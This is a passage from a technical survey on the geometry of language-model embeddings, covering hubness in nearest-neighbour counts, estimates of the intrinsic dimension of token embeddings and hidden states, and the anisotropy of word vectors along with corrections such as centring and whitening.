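Radovanović and colleagues measured the skewness of 10-occurrences in 50 real data sets to check whether the pattern holds outside simulations. The data sets included tables of measurements, gene-activity data and texts represented by word counts. They had between 47 and 10,992 points and between 3 and 100,000 coordinates. Most had positive skewness, and the highest value, 8.8, came from a set of 2,000 film reviews with 11,885 coordinates each.

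The rank correlation between the number of coordinates and the skewness was 0.62. The skewness correlated more strongly, at 0.80, with the intrinsic dimension estimated from the data, so coordinates that add no new direction of variation seem to add little hubness.

Two further tests support this. In the first, the researchers shuffled each coordinate's values across the points. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the links between coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the full number of coordinates. In a set of handwritten digits described by 216 measurements, with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49. It also rose considerably in the great majority of the high-dimensional sets, although it fell in a few, including the film reviews.

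The second test in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2009) used principal component analysis, which replaces the coordinates with a smaller number that keep as much of the variance as possible. Skewness in the real data sets hardly changed until only a small percentage of the new coordinates was left, and then it dropped suddenly. Hubs therefore remain when only redundant coordinates are removed, and removing enough coordinates to eliminate them also discards real information.

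Real data also tends to form clusters, and hubs then tend to be near the centre of their own cluster. For the handwritten digits, 10-occurrence had a correlation of only −0.11 with distance from the overall mean, but −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster centre. This comparison is somewhat biased, because the researchers chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. But the gap is large and agrees with what they saw in simulated clusters.

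### Hubness without a centre

High dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. Newman, Rinott and Tversky (1983), in *Nearest neighbors and Voronoi regions in certain point processes*, studied the Poisson process, which scatters points uniformly at random through infinite space. They proved that as the dimension grows, a point's 1-occurrence, the number of points that have it as their nearest neighbour, approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of points are then not the nearest neighbour of any other point, another 37% are the nearest neighbour of exactly one, and only about 2% are the nearest neighbour of four or more, so there are no large hubs. The result also holds on a torus, a cube whose opposite faces are joined.

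Newman and Rinott (1985), in *Nearest neighbors and Voronoi volumes in high-dimensional point processes*, extended this result to other distance formulas, and they also found when hubs do form. Suppose all the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, and the distance adds up one term per coordinate, as squared Euclidean distance does. Let X, Y and Z be three independent values of a single coordinate. The outcome depends on β, the correlation between the distance term for X and Y and the one for X and Z:

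- If β is zero, the 1-occurrences follow the Poisson distribution with mean 1, and there are no hubs.
- If β is positive, the chance that a given point is anyone's nearest neighbour goes to zero as first the dimension and then the number of points go to infinity. The variance of the 1-occurrences goes to infinity. Nearly all points become antihubs, and a tiny fraction become enormous hubs.

A positive β means that some values of a coordinate are closer on average to the rest than other values are. For normally distributed coordinates and squared Euclidean distance, β is 1/4, the shared variance of 2d divided by the total variance of 8d. For uniform coordinates it is 1/7. On a torus, where each coordinate is a position on a circle, β is zero because every position has the same average distance to the rest of the circle.

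This result drew little attention to hubs at the time. *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, by Tversky, Rinott and Newman, proposed the average squared 1-occurrence as a measure of how centralised a data set is. But simulations had shown that the counts approached the limit slowly, and the researchers turned to similarity ratings from psychological experiments, which don't come from points with coordinates.

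### Dimension or density

Radovanović and colleagues answered the Poisson result in their 2009 paper by noting that an infinite, evenly scattered set of points has no mean and that its distances do not concentrate. When they simulated a Poisson process and added boundaries, which nearly all real data has, skewness appeared. They concluded that hubness is an inherent property of high-dimensional vector space.

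In 2013, Low and colleagues disputed this explanation and argued that the cause is a density gradient, a change in how crowded the data is from place to place. Salvy and colleagues take up this argument. A point's nearest neighbours tend to be on its more crowded side, so points closer to the crowded regions tend to be the nearest neighbours of more points. A boundary has the same effect, because the density drops to zero beyond it and points at the edge have neighbours only on the inner side.

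Salvy and colleagues tested the role of dimension by comparing 20,000 normally distributed points in 32 dimensions with the same number spread evenly over a sphere. The normal points had hubs near their centre, but the points on the sphere, which have no boundary and no change in density, had none.

Boundaries also distort the counts in low dimensions. For example, if points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line and k = 2, the point at 0 has the points at 1 and 2 as its neighbours, and every later point has the ones on either side of it. The 2-occurrences are therefore 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 and so on. The first is low and the third is high because the endpoint has points on only one side, so its second neighbour is the third point. Salvy and colleagues found a similar distortion among 5,000 points spread evenly over a square.

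On the line, a point near the end has the highest count. Reyes (2025), in *Explaining Hubness by the Expected k-occurrences*, derived a formula for the average k-occurrence at each position in a data set and also found that central points do not always have high counts. For points spread evenly over a square, the formula closely matched the simulated counts.

A boundary has a mild effect in one dimension, where no point's count exceeds 1.5 times the average. The effect becomes severe in high dimensions, where almost all the volume is near a boundary.

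The evidence supports Low and colleagues on one point, that dimension alone does not cause hubs, since an evenly covered sphere or a torus has none. These cases contradict *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), which still describes hubness as a general consequence of high-dimensional geometry, regardless of the distribution. Radovanović and colleagues had already narrowed their own claim by 2010, when they attributed hubness to data distributions in high-dimensional space and used β to explain why data without a centre has no hubs.

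A density gradient alone does not produce large hubs either. In the simulations, the normal distribution had the same kind of gradient in 3 dimensions as in 100, but the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions and 19.210 in 100. The gradient makes points in some positions more likely to be nearest neighbours, and the dimension determines how much more likely. Large hubs therefore require both a density gradient and high dimension. Data with thousands of coordinates usually has both, because it is rarely spread evenly over a surface with no edge.

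The remaining disagreement is about whether more data would help. Salvy and colleagues hold that it would not, because the density gradient is a property of the distribution, not the sample. But as Radovanović and colleagues note, older theorems imply that hubs disappear if the number of points goes to infinity while the dimension stays fixed. Each point's neighbours then lie so close to it that the density around them is practically constant. The number of points this takes grows exponentially with the dimension, so in practice Salvy and colleagues are right about data with a high intrinsic dimension. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the answer depends on the intrinsic dimension of the vectors.

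## How many dimensions word vectors fill

Distance concentration and hubness depend more on the intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors, the number of directions in which they really vary, than on their number of coordinates. For the token embeddings of current language models, most estimates that exclude a small group of unusually short vectors are between 10 and 20. Estimates that include them can be in the hundreds.

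### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses this to derive TwoNN, an estimator of intrinsic dimension that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points around a given point have a constant density. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has a volume proportional to r₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has a volume proportional to r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ. These two volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution, so the probability that the shell is more than t times as large as the ball is 1/(1 + t). The density cancels out. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁, the shell is μᵈ − 1 times as large as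 the ball, and therefore

probability that μ exceeds x = 1/xᵈ.

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for about one point in a thousand. The higher the dimension, the closer the ratios are to 1. The value of d that best fits the ratios of N points is

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

For example, take five points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.80. Their logarithms add up to 1.21, so the estimate is 5/1.21 = 4.1 dimensions. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut, ln 2 / ln μ, which uses only the median ratio μ. Here the median is 1.20, so the estimate is 3.8.

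Facco and colleagues tested the method on sets of 2,500 points whose dimension they knew. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined, it estimated 14.09 dimensions. For a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, it estimated 2.01, because a point's two nearest neighbours lie on the same layer of the sheet as the point itself.

### Estimating dimension from neighbour counts

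The second method also uses the growth of volume, but over many neighbours of a single point. If the points around a token have constant density, the number of them within radius r is proportional to rᵈ, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is a straight line with slope d. A token with 10 others within distance 1 and 160 within distance 2 has a local dimension of 4, because doubling the radius multiplies the count by 16, which is 2⁴.

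Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, fitted such lines for every token in three models. In GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates, the 1,694 tokens that contain a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, and the other 48,563 had a median of 498. Tokens without digits had much lower medians in the other two models, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates: 10.5 in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, and 5.6 in Mistral 7B.

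### Testing whether the tokens form a manifold

Many methods for analysing word vectors assume that the vectors lie on a manifold, a shape that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension when viewed closely enough at any point. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

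They used two null hypotheses, the assumptions that a test tries to reject. The first is that the tokens around a given token are a sample from a manifold, in which case the slope of the log-log plot should stay constant at small radii. The second, which is weaker, is that they are a sample from a fibre bundle, which can have one dimension close up and a lower one farther out, as a long, narrow ribbon does. At radii smaller than the ribbon's width, the number of tokens grows like an area, with slope 2. At larger radii it grows like a length, with slope 1. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. It would rise at a point on the stick of a lollipop, where a small radius covers only the thin stick and a larger one reaches the ball.

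For each token, the test counts the other tokens within every radius, estimates the slope at each step, and looks for abrupt changes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. A single genuine rejection shows that the vocabulary as a whole is not a manifold, but a token passing the test doesn't prove that it is.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Share of vocabulary | Reject fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
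| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues concluded that none of the four vocabularies is a manifold. But the shares of tokens flagged are close to the 0.1% that the test would flag by chance. To guard against this, the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires much smaller p-values when there are many tests. The result therefore depends on whether the p-values they list are from before or after the correction. If they are from before, only one token in the four models would pass at the 0.001 level, Llemma's "clojure" (the name of a programming language), though the smallest p-value in each of the other models would still pass at 0.01.

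The researchers suggest that the flagged tokens often have several meanings or grammatical roles. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. They also say that GPT-2's flagged tokens can only begin a word, and that Pythia's are nearly all fragments with little meaning. The full lists fit these descriptions only in part. Of GPT-2's 68 tokens, 45 are labelled "must start a word", and Pythia's list includes whole words such as "psychotic", "Hebrew", "chairman" and "Austria". Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but no English word is on both of their lists. If ambiguity in the language caused the irregularities, one would expect some overlap.

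Robinson and colleagues infer that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains a flagged token, the model's output will probably vary more for that prompt. They support this with a theorem that a typical transformer preserves the shape of the token set in its output, provided one collects enough output tokens. They conclude on a conference poster that neither longer context windows nor fine-tuning removes the resulting instabilities, and suggest that these may explain why models handle some tokens erratically. But they did not measure whether outputs vary more, and preserving a shape does not determine how much the output will change. Someone could test this hypothesis by swapping flagged tokens for near-synonyms in many prompts.

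### Short vectors and high estimates

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found a simpler cause for the very high dimension estimates. Many embedding tables contain a group of unusually short vectors. These lie near the origin, so each is closer to almost every other token than those tokens are to each other. The two nearest neighbours of almost any token are therefore two short vectors at almost the same distance. If these distances are 1.000 and 1.002, the ratio for that token alone gives an estimate of 500 dimensions.

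Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors and repeated the estimates, using a method like TwoNN that takes five neighbours for each token. As an alternative to removing vectors, Quemy scaled them all to length 1.

| Model | Coordinates | All tokens | Shortest tenth removed | All scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 | 17 |
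| Gemma 4 | 5,376 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 5,120 | 754 | 74 | 34 |

Removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly. Putting back a random quarter of the removed short vectors brought back almost all of the effect, so a few hundred or a few thousand of them are enough to distort the estimate for an entire vocabulary. The estimate for Gemma 4 does not change because its vectors all have the same length. Scaling does not always help. In GLM-4.7 it raised the estimate from 71 to 90, which Quemy attributes to 485 almost-zero vectors that share one direction and so end up at a single point.

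The Pythia rows revise a result from Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), who found in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* that intrinsic dimension is far below the number of coordinates and that the gap widens in larger models. Quemy reproduced their figures for the Pythia models, which rise from 27 to 122. Without the short vectors, the figures rise only from 10 to 17, so the gap is even wider.

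Quemy also ran the released test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for 3 tokens before the removal and 2 after, no more than chance would produce at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Given these results and the shares in the four full vocabularies, the evidence for special irregular tokens is weak.

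Quemy calls the high estimates an artefact, which is fair if the goal is to describe how training arranged the vocabulary. But the short vectors are real neighbours in a Euclidean search of the full table. In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the vectors includes the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other tokens.

Almost all random pairs of tokens can be at similar distances even when the local dimension is low. For example, a string that runs in straight stretches from (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 0, 1, …) and so on through all 4,096 coordinates is one-dimensional up close. But two random points on it are almost always on stretches that don't touch, which puts them between 1 and 1.41 apart. Local dimension determines how a token's nearest neighbours are spaced, while the distances between random pairs depend on how many directions the whole cloud occupies.

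### Hidden states across layers

Researchers apply the same estimators to hidden states. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and treated each text's hidden states at each layer as one cloud of points. They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, whose hidden states all have 4,096 coordinates. The estimated dimension of a cloud was typically around 10. It peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling a text's tokens raised the peak.

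In all four models, texts with a higher dimension were also harder to predict. The logarithm of the dimension correlated positively with the average prediction loss, starting in the early layers. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the model's final step, where the scores for the next token are a linear function of the last hidden state, so the two have nearly the same dimension. If the scores vary in more directions, the softmax can spread probability over more tokens. In a simplified case where all probability distributions over a set of tokens are equally likely, the average uncertainty grows roughly as the logarithm of the dimension. In Llama, the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the uncertainty was 0.6. This does not show that a low dimension causes good predictions, because predictable text could produce both.

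The result depends on which hidden states the cloud includes. Other researchers used only the last token from each of many texts and found a dimension of around 40, which shuffling lowered. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the last tokens of unrelated texts are only weakly related in meaning.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates, the TwoNN estimate peaked at 19 to 22, or 1–3% of the coordinates, and then fell towards the final layer. A second estimator gave similar values except on the raw token embeddings, where its values were much higher. The paper attributes this to the embeddings' nearly uniform distribution, but the short vectors that Quemy found could also be responsible.

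*Less is More* (2025) estimated a separate dimension around each hidden state from its 128 nearest neighbours and found wide variation between tokens. Fine-tuning the model RoBERTa on a set of dialogues lowered the average dimension by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same source, but by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. The researchers also trained small models on addition modulo 197. In the runs that eventually solved new sums, the dimension on the training data began to fall as accuracy on the new sums began to rise. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) likewise reports a possible link between lower dimension and better generalisation.

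### Noise, sample size and scale

Estimates of dimension depend on the distance to the neighbours they use. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. With a random sample of about 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly gave 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close that the noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend computing the estimate for samples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

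Too few points can also raise the estimate. For random samples of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens from Pythia-160M, Quemy obtained median TwoNN estimates of 161, 78 and 28, compared with 14 for the full vocabulary. A small sample probably leaves out most of a token's real neighbours, so the short vectors become its nearest neighbours instead. However, Quemy's method underestimated the dimension of artificial data, giving 28 for data with 40 dimensions and 45 for data with 80.

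Local estimates at small radii are especially unreliable. For Llemma 7B, Robinson and colleagues report a small-radius dimension of more than a million, in a space with only 4,096 coordinates. The estimate is this high because many tokens lie at almost exactly the same distance from a given token, so the number of tokens within the radius jumps while the radius hardly changes.

### What a fixed radius contains

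For anyone who uses Euclidean distances, the main consequence is that the same radius can give very different neighbourhoods around different tokens. At the median dimensions that Robinson, Dey and Sweet measured in GPT-2, increasing the radius by 1% adds about 17% more tokens around a token containing a digit. Around other tokens, the same increase multiplies the number of tokens within the radius by about 140, over the range of radii where that slope holds. At the median dimension of 41 that Quemy measured with the short vectors removed, a 10% increase still multiplies the number by 50. In Llemma and Mistral, nearly half of the few tokens with digits are isolated from all the others.

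Tokens also differ in how closely related their neighbours are. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured dimension differently, by counting the directions that account for 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. Tokens with a low dimension had neighbours with similar meanings, while the neighbours of tokens with a high dimension had less in common. A distance threshold that picks out related words for one token may therefore return nothing for a second and a large, mixed group for a third. Setting each token's threshold at the distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour fixes the number of neighbours but does not make them equally similar.

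## Why word vectors lie off-centre and share a few directions

Word vectors are often spread unevenly around the origin. Their centroid may lie far from it, as GPT-J's does, and they may vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. Researchers call both patterns anisotropy. In an isotropic set, the vectors point equally often in every direction. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen vectors, which is zero for an isotropic set. An off-centre centroid raises the cosine similarity of unrelated words, and a few dominant directions can almost entirely determine which words count as similar.

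### How a shared vector raises every cosine similarity

The average dot product over all pairs in a set, counting each vector's pair with itself, equals the squared length of the centroid. If the vectors all have about the same length, the average cosine similarity is therefore close to

(length of the centroid)² / (length of a vector)².

For GPT-J's token embeddings, mwatkins's figures give 1.718² / 1.99², the average of about 0.75 mentioned earlier.

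Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, a paper on generating text by gradually removing noise from vectors, work out the effect on a single pair. They scale every vector to length 1 and split it into a direction that all tokens share and a remainder perpendicular to it. If the shared direction accounts for a fraction ρ of every vector's squared length, then

cosine of two tokens = ρ + (1 − ρ) × cosine of their remainders.

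With ρ = 0.75, two tokens with perpendicular remainders have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and two tokens whose remainders have a cosine of 0.4 have a similarity of 0.85. Remainder cosines from 0 to 1 become token similarities from 0.75 to 1. A rule such as "treat two words as related if their similarity exceeds 0.5" may work well in one model and accept nearly every pair in another.

If ρ is the same for every token, the order of the pairs doesn't change, and a search returns the same neighbours as before. The order changes when tokens differ in how much of the shared direction they contain. Tokens with more of it are more similar to almost every other token, so they are likely to be hubs. Euclidean distance between the original vectors is unaffected in either case.

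### Token embeddings in current models

Jia and colleagues also measured the input embeddings of eight recent models with roughly 7 billion parameters or more, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They drew 4,096 tokens from each model and compared each one with the rest of the vocabulary, leaving out special tokens. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.0161 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.0300 in LLaDA-8B. By the formula above, the centroid's length is about 13% to 17% of a typical vector's length, compared with 86% in GPT-J. In each model, between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had a similarity within 0.1 of zero. Related tokens still stood out, since a token's most similar partner had an average similarity between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model.

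Small models are often different. Guha's score, the average similarity plus two standard deviations, drops sharply between the smaller and larger members of several model families:

| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.2 3B | 0.294 | 3.1 8B | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3 | 4B | 0.208 | 8B | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.398 | 27B | 0.090 |

In the Llama and Qwen rows, the smaller model uses one embedding table for input and output and the larger model uses two, which suggests that sharing the table causes the anisotropy. The Gemma models share one table at both sizes, so something else must explain their drop. Guha does not settle on a cause.

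These figures describe only input embedding tables. Much of the research concerns hidden states, which can be far more anisotropic than the embeddings they start from.

### Skip-gram vectors and negative sampling

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional word2vec skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. Nearly all the input vectors pointed in roughly the same direction, and the output vectors pointed the opposite way. In GloVe vectors with the same settings, the two sets were instead noisy copies of each other.

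Mimno and Thompson trace the pattern to negative sampling, which pulls a centre word's vector towards its neighbour's output vector and pushes it away from those of a few random words. The strength of each pull or push depends on how wrong the current prediction is. Early in training all the dot products are near zero, so every pull and push has a strength of about one half. With five random words, the pushes together are five times as strong as the pull, and the two sets of vectors move apart. Once most dot products are negative, the model gives random words a low probability, and the pushes weaken until they balance the pull. For "tuesday", the pull settled at an average strength of 0.693 and each of the five pushes at 0.138.

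One test varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each number. More random words gave a larger average dot product between the vectors and their mean, and the random start made no visible difference. The width of the text window didn't change the pattern, and adding dimensions strengthened it only slightly.

Mu and Viswanath found that vectors from other methods are off-centre too. Their *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports the following lengths, to which the last column adds the average cosine similarity that the formula above implies:

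| Vectors | Average length | Length of centroid | Implied average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| GloVe, web pages | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.14 |
| Word2vec, Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

CBOW is word2vec's other version, which predicts a word from its neighbours. GloVe doesn't use negative sampling, yet its centroid is still well away from the origin, so negative sampling cannot be the only cause of off-centre vectors.

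The vectors remained anisotropic after the centroid was subtracted. Their variance fell almost exponentially over roughly the first ten of the 300 principal directions (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, in order) and then levelled off. A word's position along the top two directions depended strongly on how often the word occurs.

### Hidden states and a few dominant coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in the hidden states of three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Random words had an average cosine similarity near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a vector from a word's spelling and not its context. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer.

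A raw similarity is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random pairs. If a word's hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but those of random words average 0.99, then two occurrences of that word are typically less alike than two unrelated words. The 0.95 alone would suggest that the model represents the word nearly the same way everywhere. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average for the same layer from every similarity.

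Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, then showed that a few coordinates produced most of this anisotropy. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they computed each coordinate's share of the average over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a model with 768 coordinates, one coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average. In XLNet's final layer that coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. At those values, it adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 together add about 460.

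A coordinate that is large but constant would add the same amount to every similarity and leave the order alone. To check whether these coordinates also determine which pairs are more similar than others, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could still explain:

| Vectors | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
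|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2, last layer | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| BERT, layer 11 of 12 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| XLNet, last layer | 2.8% | 2.4% |

In the later layers of these four models, cosine similarity thus depended mostly on between one and five coordinates. The same was largely true of Euclidean distance. Shifting the whole cloud of vectors doesn't change Euclidean distance, but these coordinates also vary a great deal, and that variation does affect it. Their values depended mainly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

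When Timkey and van Schijndel set one of these coordinates to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. The effect was larger in BERT. A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity with little effect on prediction if all the unembedding vectors have nearly the same value in it. It then adds nearly the same amount to every token's score, which the softmax cancels.

### What pushes the vectors to one side

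Language models that predict the next token with a full softmax have no negative samples, so their off-centre vectors need another explanation. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) and *Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) attribute the shift to rare tokens. At each position in the training text, training moves the correct token's unembedding vector towards the current hidden state and every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates push it away from hidden states. If the hidden states share an average direction, those pushes add up in the opposite direction. In models that share one table for input and output, the shifted vectors are also the input embeddings.

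Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, report that Biś and colleagues obtained nearly perfect isotropy by subtracting the average vector. But Godey and colleagues doubt that rare tokens are the whole cause of anisotropy. They found that models that read and predict single characters or bytes, which have hardly any rare tokens, were at least as anisotropic as models with ordinary vocabularies. Three speech models were also anisotropic, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for image models were mixed. Several transformers were anisotropic, but MiT was nearly isotropic and ViT had low average cosine similarity in every layer. Most convolutional image models, an older design without attention, were isotropic.

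Their explanation is self-attention, the step in which each token gathers information from others. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. It then takes the dot products of one token's query with all the keys and applies a softmax to get the weights, which determine how much the token takes from each of the others. Training often favours sharp attention, where a few tokens get nearly all the weight. This requires large differences between the dot products.

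A shared component can produce such differences. Each query can be written as the average query plus a deviation, and each key in the same way. One term in their dot product is then the average query times the key's deviation, which grows with the length of the average query. When this term is large, tokens whose keys deviate in the direction of the average query get high scores from every query. Godey and colleagues tested this by adding the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT layer, and attention became sharper as they made the vector longer. In snapshots taken while BERT models trained, attention sharpened as the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in some layers and in opposite directions in others.

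*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models, which are transformers trained on ordinary next-token prediction, are isotropic. It also finds that isotropy did not develop during training as the earlier theories predicted. One isotropic transformer language model is enough to refute the claim that the architecture always produces anisotropy, and Godey and colleagues' own MiT result is further evidence against it. Godey and colleagues' experiments support the weaker claim that attention can use a shared component, and often does. The drift and the sharpening happen together in the BERT snapshots, so it remains unclear which one drives the other.

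Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, estimated the directions along which a model's hidden states vary locally and compared them with an equal number of perpendicular directions. An unusually large part of the training updates lay along the first set. If training keeps stretching the directions in which the vectors already vary, small initial differences between directions can grow. This would explain why a few directions come to dominate, but not where the centroid ends up.

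These mechanisms can operate together. Negative sampling explains the effect well in skip-gram vectors, where changing a single setting changed it. The rare-token explanation fits the contrast between small models with one table and larger models with two, though Gemma 2 27B is an exception. The evidence is weaker for hidden states, because nobody can switch off attention in a transformer and compare.

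### Centring, removing top directions and whitening

Three corrections are common. All of them use statistics from the whole set of vectors.

- Centring subtracts the centroid from every vector.
- Removing top directions first centres the vectors, then finds the few principal directions with the most variance and sets each vector's component along them to zero. Mu and Viswanath recommend removing about one direction per 100 dimensions.
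- Whitening centres the vectors, then rescales the cloud so that it has variance 1 in every direction. With centroid μ and covariance matrix C (the table of variances of the coordinates and covariances between them), each vector x becomes C^(−1/2)(x − μ). Standardisation is a simpler version that divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between coordinates.

An example in the plane shows how they differ. Suppose the horizontal coordinate reflects how common a word is and the vertical one reflects its meaning:

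cat = (13, 11), feline = (7, 11), car = (13, 9), automobile = (7, 9).

The centroid is (10, 10). Centring gives (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The horizontal direction has variance 9 and the vertical one has variance 1, so removing the top direction leaves only the vertical coordinate. Whitening divides the horizontal coordinate by 3. The cosine similarities between "cat" and the other words are then:

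| Correction | Feline | Car | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| Centring | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Top direction removed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Before any correction, every word looks almost identical to "cat", and "car" is the closest. Centring spreads the similarities out, but "car" is still the closest because both words are common. Removing the top direction makes "feline" the closest. Whitening gives frequency and meaning equal weight, so "feline" and "car" tie. Such a tie is less of a problem in a real space with 300 directions, because after whitening a frequency direction is only one of 300 equally weighted directions.

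Mu and Viswanath tested top-direction removal by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs on seven benchmarks. Here are the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for four of them:

| Benchmark | Word2vec before | After | GloVe before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| SimLex-999 | 44.20 | 45.10 | 40.83 | 44.97 |
| MEN | 78.20 | 79.08 | 80.49 | 81.78 |
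| RG65 | 76.08 | 78.34 | 76.96 | 74.36 |

Across the seven benchmarks, the average gain was about 1 point for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe. The only score that fell was GloVe's on RG65, which has just 65 word pairs. For sentences represented by the average of their word vectors, the gain averaged 4% over 21 data sets. On analogies the gain was only 0.4%, which Mu and Viswanath suggest is because subtracting one word's vector from another already cancels much of the common part.

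Centring alone did much less for Mimno and Thompson's skip-gram vectors. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN. This fits the formula for a shared direction, because if nearly all words contain about the same amount of it, subtracting it changes the size of the similarities but hardly their order.

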